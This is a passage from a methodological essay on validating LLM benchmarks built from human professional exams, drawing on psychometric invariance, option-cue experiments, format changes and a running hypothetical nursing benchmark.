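The models' 672 errors in the Spanish exams give no sign that they share people's most common mistakes more than the plausibility of the options would predict. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón measured how often the models chose the wrong answer most popular with people, and compared this with a baseline that weighted the wrong options by plausibility. The models chose that answer 1.25 percentage points less often than the baseline, with an interval from 4.5 points less to 2.2 points more. However, the researchers chose this baseline after seeing the data.

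Säuberli and colleagues used a different baseline, an artificial test-taker that gives the right answer the same probability on every item and divides the remaining probability equally among the distractors. Only a few very large models matched the distribution of human answers significantly better than this baseline did, and only on one set of items. This suggests that predicting which wrong answers people choose is quite separate from answering correctly.

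A model's answers can also form an unusual pattern across a whole exam. On Brazil's ENEM, for example, Taschetto and Fileto found that GPT-4o was very strong in human sciences and very weak in mathematics.

Psychometricians check for this with person-fit statistics, which compare a test-taker's answers with those expected from someone of the same overall ability. The simplest version compares the score on a group of items with the sum of the probabilities of answering each one correctly. If a candidate with GPT-4o's overall ability would be expected to get 30 of 45 mathematics questions right, the standard deviation would be about three. GPT-4o's actual score of roughly 13 would be more than five standard deviations below that. If a human candidate got this result, an exam body would suspect a misprinted paper, a medical problem or cheating. With a model, the developer should first check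 that the formulas and figures reached it intact. If they did, a single ability score describes the model badly, and the developer should report each subject separately.

### Whether the items hang together in the same way

All these comparisons bear on what psychometricians call measurement invariance, which means that items relate to ability in the same way in both groups. Researchers usually test it in three stages. Configural invariance holds if the same items cluster together in both groups, for example if questions about medicines form one cluster and questions about law another. Metric invariance also requires each item to be equally closely tied to ability in both groups, which in item response theory means that it has the same discrimination, a. Scalar invariance further requires each item to be equally hard for test-takers of equal ability, so its difficulty, b, must also be the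 same.

Comparing the average ability of models and people requires scalar invariance, at least for enough items to link the two groups. Uniform DIF breaks scalar invariance, and non-uniform DIF also breaks metric invariance. In the chemistry study, a chatbot and a student who both got 75% right can't be called equally good at chemistry without specifying the kind of question. One remedy is to compare the groups only on the unflagged items, but that covers less of the subject.

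A factor analysis would show whether an exam's questions form the same clusters for models as for people. The nursing developer can't run one on individual items, because 40 items have 780 correlations between them and the answers of 12 models can't support more than 11 dimensions, however many there really are. A more practical plan is to give the 200-question exam to a few hundred models of very different strength and calculate one score per topic. If scores for medicines and law correlate at 0.3 among candidates and 0.8 among models, the exam separates knowledge of the two subjects much better in people, because a model that is good at one is usually good at the other.

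Most comparisons of factor structure use questionnaires about personality or work. Because these questionnaires have no right answers, the results don't carry over to exams, but the comparisons do show mistakes a developer could make.

One mistake is to count factors without checking which items they contain. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), people's answers to a personality questionnaire and GPT-4's answers both suggested seven factors. The factors from people's answers made sense, but GPT-4's were mostly arbitrary mixtures of items. The researchers collected 401 more responses from each model at each of ten temperatures, and the factors were still arbitrary. They suggest that the models may not have these personality traits at all.

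A more mundane explanation is that these responses came from one model at a time and differed mainly by chance, whereas factors in human data come from differences between people. If one nurse filled in the same questionnaire 401 times, the small differences between the forms would probably produce arbitrary factors too. The nursing developer would make the same mistake by running one model 400 times and analysing the results as if they came from 400 models.

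Another mistake is to trust a high similarity score. Researchers often compare factors with a congruence coefficient, calculated from the loadings, which show how closely each item is tied to a factor. With x for people's loadings and y for models', it is

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 for people and 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7 for models. The items with the highest loadings in one group have the lowest in the other, yet φ is 0.60 because all the loadings are positive. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares LLMs with people on workplace questionnaires and accounts for this by estimating how similar the factors would look by chance. On a 17-item measure of engagement at work, the average similarity was 0.859, but chance alone produced 0.764. Ten of the models had respectable scores that were within the range of chance.

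The same paper found that, on each of four questionnaires, a general factor accounted for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the shared variation in LLMs' answers than in people's. Models' benchmark scores also show a strong general factor, although the cause may be different.

Good reliability does not guarantee the right structure either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a standard personality test to three LLMs. Reliability looked good on a common measure, but the expected five factors fit the answers very poorly. The models also tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. On a multiple-choice exam, a preference for one option letter could similarly make unrelated items appear related.

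### The case against giving AI human tests

If items behave so differently for models, perhaps nobody should use human exams to test them. Sühr and colleagues take this position. They say that reading a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait is an ontological error, a mistake about what kind of thing one is measuring.

Their argument has two parts. First, an exam body estimates how items behave from the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. An LLM doesn't belong to that population, so the estimates may be wrong for it. The test will still produce a score, but the score will lack its intended meaning and may not predict what the model does elsewhere. This part is largely empirical, and the chemistry results support it.

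The other part of the objection would hold even if the items behaved the same way for models and people. Researchers developed human constructs by studying people, who have bodies and social lives, and models may have quite different regularities worth measuring. This objection is strongest for personality and intelligence, and weaker for a licensing exam, whose plan describes tasks rather than traits. For example, a dose calculation has the same correct answer whether a person or a model does it.

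A defender of exams can reply that a test may require the same skill of two groups even if they find different items hard. Imagine two classes of nursing students, one with calculators and one without. Items with awkward decimals would be harder only for the class without calculators, so they would show clear DIF. But a student in either class will fail without knowing to divide the prescribed amount by the concentration. The causal account of validity that Borsboom and colleagues proposed supports this reply, since it doesn't require the items to have the same order of difficulty in every group.

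The reply works only if the item can't be answered correctly without the skill. A model that has memorised the item or picks up a clue from the options can answer correctly without it. The developer has to rule this out with new items and careful review, because a DIF analysis can't rule it out.

A model's success on hard exam questions doesn't guarantee success on easier ones. When a nurse passes an exam, people assume that she can also do easier things that the exam didn't test. That assumption is usually safe because nurses find roughly the same things easy. But the chatbots in the chemistry study nearly always answered item 17 correctly, which more than half the students missed, and failed about half the time on item 6, which 92% of students got right.

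The two sides disagree about the same-competence claim. Sühr and colleagues deny that a human test supports it unless researchers validate the construct and the measurement model again for LLMs. The reply defends a limited version, that the model has the skill its correct answers require. Neither argument undermines the good-score claim, which only requires the model to get enough of the exam's questions right. The ranking claim is also largely unaffected because it compares models with each other. The benchmark and the exam can rank models in the same order even if, on both tests, models tend to miss different questions than people do.

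Licensing exams also leave out questions that every candidate would get right, such as whether a patient who has just been given the maximum daily dose of a drug should have another dose an hour later. A model might fail some of these questions, and neither the exam nor a benchmark that follows its plan would reveal it. The developer could write 40 such questions, confirm that nearly all of the 200 students answer them correctly, and report the models' scores on them separately.

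## Experiments that change the answer format

A model that chooses 5 mL in the dosage question may have divided 250 by 50, or it may have multiplied each option by 50 until one came to 250. The second method takes less understanding because the options supply an answer to check, but both methods earn the same score. To tell such cases apart, researchers keep the content of a question and change how the model receives or answers it. They often interpret a fall in the score as a format effect, a change caused by how an item is presented or answered rather than by the competence it targets. That interpretation is safe only if the new format doesn't also make the question harder for people who have the competence.

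### How a model can score without the competence

Options often contain clues to the right answer. Item writers tend to qualify the right answer so that nobody can dispute it, which makes it longer or more specific than the distractors. Many distractors are also altered versions of the right answer, so if three options mention potassium and one mentions sodium, the answer is probably one of the three.

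Candidates can use partial knowledge to eliminate wrong options. A candidate asked to pick the painkiller from four drugs can rule out two antibiotics and guess between the other two, so she may answer correctly without knowing which one is the painkiller.

A preference for one position can also raise a model's score. Suppose C is the right answer to 40% of the 40 nursing items, and a model knows 24 answers and picks C for the other 16. It would get about six of those 16 right, compared with four if the developer had spread the right answers evenly.

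### Hiding the question

The bluntest experiment removes the question and leaves only the options. A model that needs the question should then do no better than guessing.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four models a few solved examples, then asked them to pick answers on three benchmarks from the choices alone, without seeing the questions. The models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, on a common-sense test called HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the difference in style probably gave many answers away.

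They then looked for the cause. To test for memorisation, they showed the question with four identical copies of the right answer, so only a model that remembered the letter could succeed. Scores stayed near the baseline. On two of the benchmarks, models did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four, which suggests the models were comparing options. Models could also sometimes work out the missing question. In 43 cases, one model invented a question that one of the options could answer and then picked the right option. The invented question matched the original in meaning in 42% of these cases.

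This last result is also the main confound. Suppose the options are "stop the transfusion", "slow the transfusion", "give paracetamol and continue" and "check again in an hour". An experienced nurse who saw only these options, and not the question, would use her nursing knowledge to guess that the patient is reacting badly to a transfusion and choose the first.

Newer models are better at picking the right answer when the question is hidden. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Some of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. Without the question, the weakest reasoning model did better than the strongest of the other models, and the best reasoning model scored 13 points above chance.

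Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. On questions it had not trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 0.19 and 0.34. The LLM-written distractors in MMLU-Pro seem to have made the right answers easier to spot. Without the training, the model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. These results show that the options contain clues, but not that other models rely on them when they can also read the question.

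A developer can run the nursing items this way in a few minutes. A model guessing at random would get at least 16 of the 40 items right less than 3% of the time, so a score that high is a reason to rewrite the options.

### An invented organ

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version, in which the model sees the questions but can't know the answers because they are about an invented organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. This produced 488 questions in English, which the same models translated into French.

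Fourteen models answered the questions without seeing either textbook. They averaged 64% (65.7% in English and 61.8% in French). Two physicians who had recently taken at least one part of the American exam answered a sample of 100 English questions, and each scored 27%, about what guessing would produce. They rated the questions' quality almost seven out of seven.

The researchers then examined how another model, DeepSeek-V3, reached its answers. It scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% on the options alone. Writing out its reasoning made almost no difference to the score, but revealed some of the model's methods. It favored very specific answers, on the grounds that exam writers would make the right answer specific. It also applied information about real autoimmune diseases to the fictional ones and invented facts about the organ. The options it chose were not significantly longer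 or shorter than the others.

Griot and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests may overestimate what models understand about medicine. Their study shows that a model can score far above chance on professional-looking questions without knowing the facts they ask about. But language models wrote both the questions and the options, and other models may be unusually good at recognising which option a language model would mark as correct. Even a model trained to answer from the options alone got only 39% on MMLU, where many of the questions come from human exams. The 64% is therefore a poor estimate of what a model could score on a real medical exam without medical knowledge.

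The comparison with physicians is also weak. There were only two, and they said they had guessed because the terms were unfamiliar. Physicians might have done better if they had been told that the organ was fictional and asked to use every trick they knew from their own exams. Another useful control would be a second set of options written by people who had read the textbook.

Scores on questions about the invented organ correlated at 0.77 with scores on MedQA, which uses real licensing questions. Griot and colleagues suggest that progress on medical benchmarks may partly reflect better pattern recognition. The general factor in model scores would produce the same correlation, so this result can't establish whether they are right.

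### Reordering the options

Reordering the options shows whether a model's answer depends on their position. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions so that each option appeared in every position. They counted a question as flipped if the model did not choose the same answer in every rotation. The first two columns below are their results, and the last is a calculation explained after the table.

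| Model | Correct | Flipped | Flips expected from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 23% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 20% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 31% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 55% | 54% |

Even when the flip rate is 20% or more, much of it may reflect questions that the model can't answer. Suppose a model can answer some questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its guess-corrected score gives the share it can answer, and on each of the others it has a 1 in 64 chance of picking the same answer in all four rotations. The last column shows the flip rate this would produce, which is close to the real one for every model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the calculated rate is within about one percentage point of the real one for all four models.

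Models don't guess blindly, and some of their wrong answers are probably stable, so the agreement with the expected flip rate may be partly a coincidence. Still, a flip rate near the expected value gives little reason to think that option order interferes with questions the model can answer, while a rate far above it would give reason to think so.

Flips also differ from a preference for one answer position. Hanna and Feng measured this preference by how much accuracy varied with the position of the right answer. When Llama reasoned before answering, the standard deviation fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, so the model no longer favoured a position much, but its flip rate stayed above 50%.

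Rotating the answer options can break some questions. In this sample, 78 questions had an option such as "all of the above", which makes no sense at the top of the list. For the nursing benchmark, the developer should reword these options first, then give every item in all four orders and average the results. Averaging evens out any preference for a position, but the four answers still count as one item.

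### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

A harsher change replaces the right answer with "none of the others", which then becomes correct. The model can no longer succeed by recognising a familiar phrase and has to reject every other option.

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) made this change to MMLU and to the private UNED-ACCESS questions from Spain. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on UNED-ACCESS. On the English MMLU questions, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

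The researchers take the falls in score as a sign that models recall answers more than they reason, and the larger fall on the public questions as a sign of contamination. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score suggests another cause. A model guessing at random would pick "none of the others" about 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 9%, must be avoiding it. The researchers point out that this option is rarely right in ordinary tests, and models may have learned that. A model with this habit would lose points on questions it understood as well as on questions it had memorised.

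A training experiment supports this explanation. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on questions where "none of the above" was sometimes correct. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% on questions where that option was correct, but stayed at about 64% on ordinary questions. The training changed how the model handled the option without noticeably adding to its knowledge. Accuracy fell from 64% to 55% on questions where "none of the above" was wrong, which shows that the model had also begun to choose it too readily.

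Other models already have the opposite habit of choosing "none" too often. When Raman and colleagues hid the question, reasoning models chose "none" 56% of the time, although it was right in only 25% of cases. In their written reasoning, the models often treated the task as a trick question.

Removing the right answer can also spoil a question. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question whose right answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" is the next best answer, and a sensible test-taker might choose it. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models generally choose whichever option seems least wrong. Many exams ask candidates to do the same when they ask for the best answer. The problem is smaller for calculations, since a model that has worked out 5 mL can compare that result with the options and find no match. Accuracy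 fell much less in mathematics than in business ethics.

A fairer version, used by Raman and colleagues, makes "none of the others" the right answer in a quarter of the items and a distractor in the rest. Reporting the two groups separately shows whether a model chooses the option too rarely or too often.

### More options, several right answers

Adding answer options makes a random guess less likely to be right, but weak options are easy to rule out. Raman and colleagues hid the questions and showed models only the options. After correcting for the number of options, they found that most models without reasoning training scored lower on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, than on MMLU, which has four. Reasoning models, however, scored higher on MMLU-Pro than the other models did on MMLU.

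The Polish medical exams offer a larger test, because many of their questions have several right answers in disguise. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, collected 38,431 questions from the final exams for medical and dental graduates and from specialist exams for doctors, pharmacists and laboratory staff. Some were official English versions. Each question has five options. The researchers were able to alter 68% of the questions in one of four ways:

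- Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations such as "1, 3 and 4" as options. The altered version removes the combinations, and the model has to name every true statement.
- Others include an option such as "answers C and D are correct". The altered version removes it and asks the model to mark every right answer.
- In a third group, "none of the answers is correct" replaces the right answer.
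- The rest become open questions without options.

They tested 21 models. The headline result covers the first three changes, which lowered the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, by 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 points on the Polish ones. These are its scores on the Polish final exam for medical graduates, with each change compared on the same questions:

| Change | Original | Altered | Fall in points |
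|---|---|---|---|
| Name every true statement | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Mark every right answer | 83% | 55% | 27 |
| "None is correct" becomes the answer | 88% | 53% | 36 |

Lasik and colleagues conclude that standard multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence. The results don't establish this, because the first two changes would also lower a doctor's score. An answer counts only if the whole set is right, so a doctor who judges 91% of statements correctly would get a five-statement question right only 62% of the time, if her mistakes are independent. With the original options, she could often find the right combination after judging two or three statements. The third change has the problems already described for "none of the others". The researchers did not give the altered questions to people, so nobody knows how much of the 28.4 or 31 points is specific to models.

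Some of the score drops in the study probably have little to do with medicine or test-taking tricks. When asked to name every true statement, Gemma 3 12B fell from 63% to 41% on the English version of the graduates' exam and from 58% to under 3% on the Polish one. The researchers restricted what models could output and report that some then produced long numbers instead of a list of statements. They lifted the restriction for those models, but similar failures may remain in the results.

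The instructions mattered just as much on the original questions. An earlier version included a sample answer, which some models tended to copy. With simpler instructions and restricted output, the average score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 17% to 56%. Another model, MediPhi, gained nearly four points on the Polish exams from the three alterations, which happened to favor its tendency to choose "none of the answers is correct".

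### Asking for an open answer

Removing the answer options prevents every trick that relies on them, but then someone has to mark the answers. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a second model receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and checks whether the two answers agree. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference.

The first test of the method used hard competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, measured agreement. Even a very small model agreed almost perfectly with the program (0.97). DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it.

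Multiple-choice results agreed with the program at only 0.26. The tested model solved about 52% of the problems in open form. If it had solved the same problems in multiple-choice form and guessed blindly on the rest, the agreement would have been about 0.75. The options evidently helped it much more than lucky guessing would have.

For natural-language questions, people marked 800 answers to each of MMLU-Pro and the science test GPQA Diamond. The best of the matching models agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. When models had to answer in their own words, some changed places in the ranking, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points across the models.

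Removing the answer options also changes which questions can be used, and this confounds the comparison between formats. Many multiple-choice questions depend on their options. For example, "Which of the following is most urgent?" has no definite answer without them. Chandak and colleagues had to leave out more than half of the questions, and science and engineering made up a larger share of those that remained. The nursing benchmark would probably keep its dosage calculations but lose much of its law and ethics, so the open version would no longer follow the exam plan. Multiple-choice and open scores are comparable only on the questions that appear in both versions.

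Open scores should also be lower because guessing no longer helps. Raman and colleagues allow for this by adding the expected gain from blind guessing to the open score. With k options, their measure of exploitation is

exploitation = multiple-choice accuracy − (open accuracy × (k − 1)/k + 1/k)

If the model that scored 75% on the nursing items scores 55% when the options are removed, guessing at random among four options on the items it missed would raise its score to about 66%. Only help from the options beyond a random guess can explain the nine points between 66% and 75%.

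By this measure, nearly all the models Raman and colleagues tested gained more from the options than guessing would give them. Before the correction, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options. Picking the option closest to a wrong result explained only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

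Part of the gap may come from marking, because a program compared the open answers with the reference and could count a right answer as wrong if it was worded differently. Hanna and Feng show how large this effect can be. They had GPT-4.1 mini answer MMLU questions without seeing the options, then matched its answers to the options in two ways. Its score was 47% when software matched them by text similarity and 82% when a language model did. Neither figure is quite right, because the software missed correct answers and the language model could use the options to repair wrong ones.

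Models also make mistakes when they mark answers. In the Polish study, medical experts accepted 220 of 743 open answers, and the marking model accepted 270. The kappa between the experts and the model was 0.65. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63% on the open questions, as marked by that model.

For questions that need their options, one compromise is to have the model reason about the question alone, then show it the options and have it immediately give a letter. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores under this procedure remained a good guide to open-ended performance. However, most reasoning models can't follow it because they start reasoning again as soon as they see the options.

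### What the same changes do to people

People can also answer some reading comprehension questions without the text. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) removed the texts from the reading section of the American admissions test. College students still scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal scores on the full test did better, and the questions that were hard with the texts tended to be hard without them. The researchers concluded that the section substantially measures something other than reading comprehension.

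The test's owners later revised it. In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave the new questions without the texts to 350 high school juniors and compared their results with those of 10,000 students who had the texts. Education Week (1994) reported the findings. The juniors beat chance but did worse than the other students, by up to 21 points on some questions. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* is more critical and classifies over 60% of the new items as flawed.

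Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, disputed the original conclusion, and their objection applies equally to models. Correct answers without the text prove that there is another way to reach them, but students who have the text may still read it. The correlation with verbal scores may arise because good test-takers know more tricks, or because good readers are better at inferring what a missing text was about.

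Research on open questions is more reassuring for human test-takers. In a 2003 meta-analysis, the psychometrician Michael Rodriguez collected 56 correlations between multiple-choice and open tests from 29 studies and corrected them for unreliability. The correlations varied widely, but their average was close to 1 when both versions used the same stems. It was lower when the stems differed, especially if the open test used essays. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) found that multiple-choice and open reading questions predicted the school grades of 7,581 German pupils about equally well.

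Correlations don't depend on how high the scores are, so a fall in a model's score doesn't contradict the human research. But a large change in the ranking of models would suggest that the format matters more for models than for people. Chandak and colleagues report ranking changes that suggest this, although rankings of closely matched models change easily.

### Subtracting the human drop

To find out how much of a fall in score is specific to a model, the developer needs to test people in the new format too. Suppose all 40 nursing items can be answered without their options. The model that answered 30 correctly with the options answers 22 correctly without them, missing ten it had answered correctly and correctly answering two it had missed. The exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.04, so the format probably made a real difference to this model.

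The 200 students, randomly split between the two formats, average 74% with options and 62% without. Removing the options lowers the students' average by 12 points and the model's score by 20, so only 8 points of the model's drop are specific to it. If a developer reported the whole drop as evidence of test-taking tricks, the same reasoning would imply that the students use them too.

Even the 8 points are uncertain, because the margin of error on the model's fall is about 16 points. The part specific to the model could be anything from −8 to 24 points. Distinguishing an 8-point difference from zero would take about 160 items, even if the students' fall were known exactly. The developer should also read the ten lost answers, because three marking mistakes would explain almost all of the 8 points.

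Subtracting points works here because the model and the students start at nearly the same score. It is misleading when a model starts near the ceiling, where the same increase in difficulty lowers the score by fewer points. Converting the scores to log-odds corrects for this. The students' fall from 74% to 62% is a drop of 0.56 in log-odds, and the same drop would take a model from 95% to 92%. If that model fell by 12 points, as the students did, about 9 of the points would be specific to the model.

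Published figures for "none of the above" show how much the choice of scale can matter. Tam and colleagues cite a study by DiBattista and others in which students averaged 61% on ordinary questions and 42% when that option was correct. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 91% to 66% on MMLU. In percentage points, the model's drop was about 6 points larger than the students'. In log-odds, a drop equal to the students' would have taken DeepSeek-V3 only to 82%, about 16 points above its actual score. The students and the model answered different questions, so both comparisons are rough, but the model's drop does seem larger than the format's difficulty for people would explain.

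### Two competences in two formats

Falls in average scores can't show whether the benchmark still distinguishes models by what they know about nursing. For such problems, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske's 1959 paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each, then comparing the correlations. For the nursing benchmark, the traits could be knowledge of nursing and of law, and the methods multiple choice and open questions. All the models would take all four tests.

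The scores below are invented. Models A and B show a case where competence dominates, and models C and D show one where format dominates.

| | Nursing, multiple choice | Nursing, open | Law, multiple choice | Law, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 76 | 57 | 48 |
| Model B | 59 | 50 | 83 | 75 |
| Model C | 84 | 52 | 82 | 50 |
| Model D | 65 | 66 | 63 | 64 |

Model A is better at nursing than model B in both formats, and B is better at law in both. Open questions lower all their scores by eight or nine points, but someone choosing a model for nursing would pick A from either test. Model C beats model D on both multiple-choice tests and loses to it on both open ones. C's 84% in multiple-choice nursing reflects how it handles options more than what it knows, and someone who needed open answers would choose the wrong model if they relied on the multiple-choice scores.

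With more models, the same patterns appear in the correlations. If scores depend mainly on competence, the two nursing tests might correlate at 0.80 and the two multiple-choice tests at 0.45. If scores depend mainly on format, the figures might be reversed. Campbell and Fiske required different measures of one trait to correlate more highly than measures of different traits that use the same method.

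This is hard to test on models because the general factor may make all the correlations high, and 12 models are too few to tell a correlation of 0.90 from one of 0.80. Including some models with unusual strengths, such as one trained on medical texts and another on legal texts, would make a difference easier to detect.

Traub and Fisher used this design with people in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977), giving 199 eighth-grade pupils mathematical and verbal questions in three formats. They found little sign that format changed what the mathematics tests measured, and only weak evidence that the open-ended verbal questions measured something different.

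The nursing developer could give the four tests to students as well as models, but would need to include some law students, since nursing students have little reason to know law. If the students' scores follow the pattern of models A and B, and the models' scores follow that of C and D, the multiple-choice test measures mainly nursing knowledge in students and mainly skill with options in models. Before accepting that result, the developer should have people mark a sample of the open answers, because a marking program that rejects a model's style of answering would lower both of the model's open scores and produce the same pattern as C and D.
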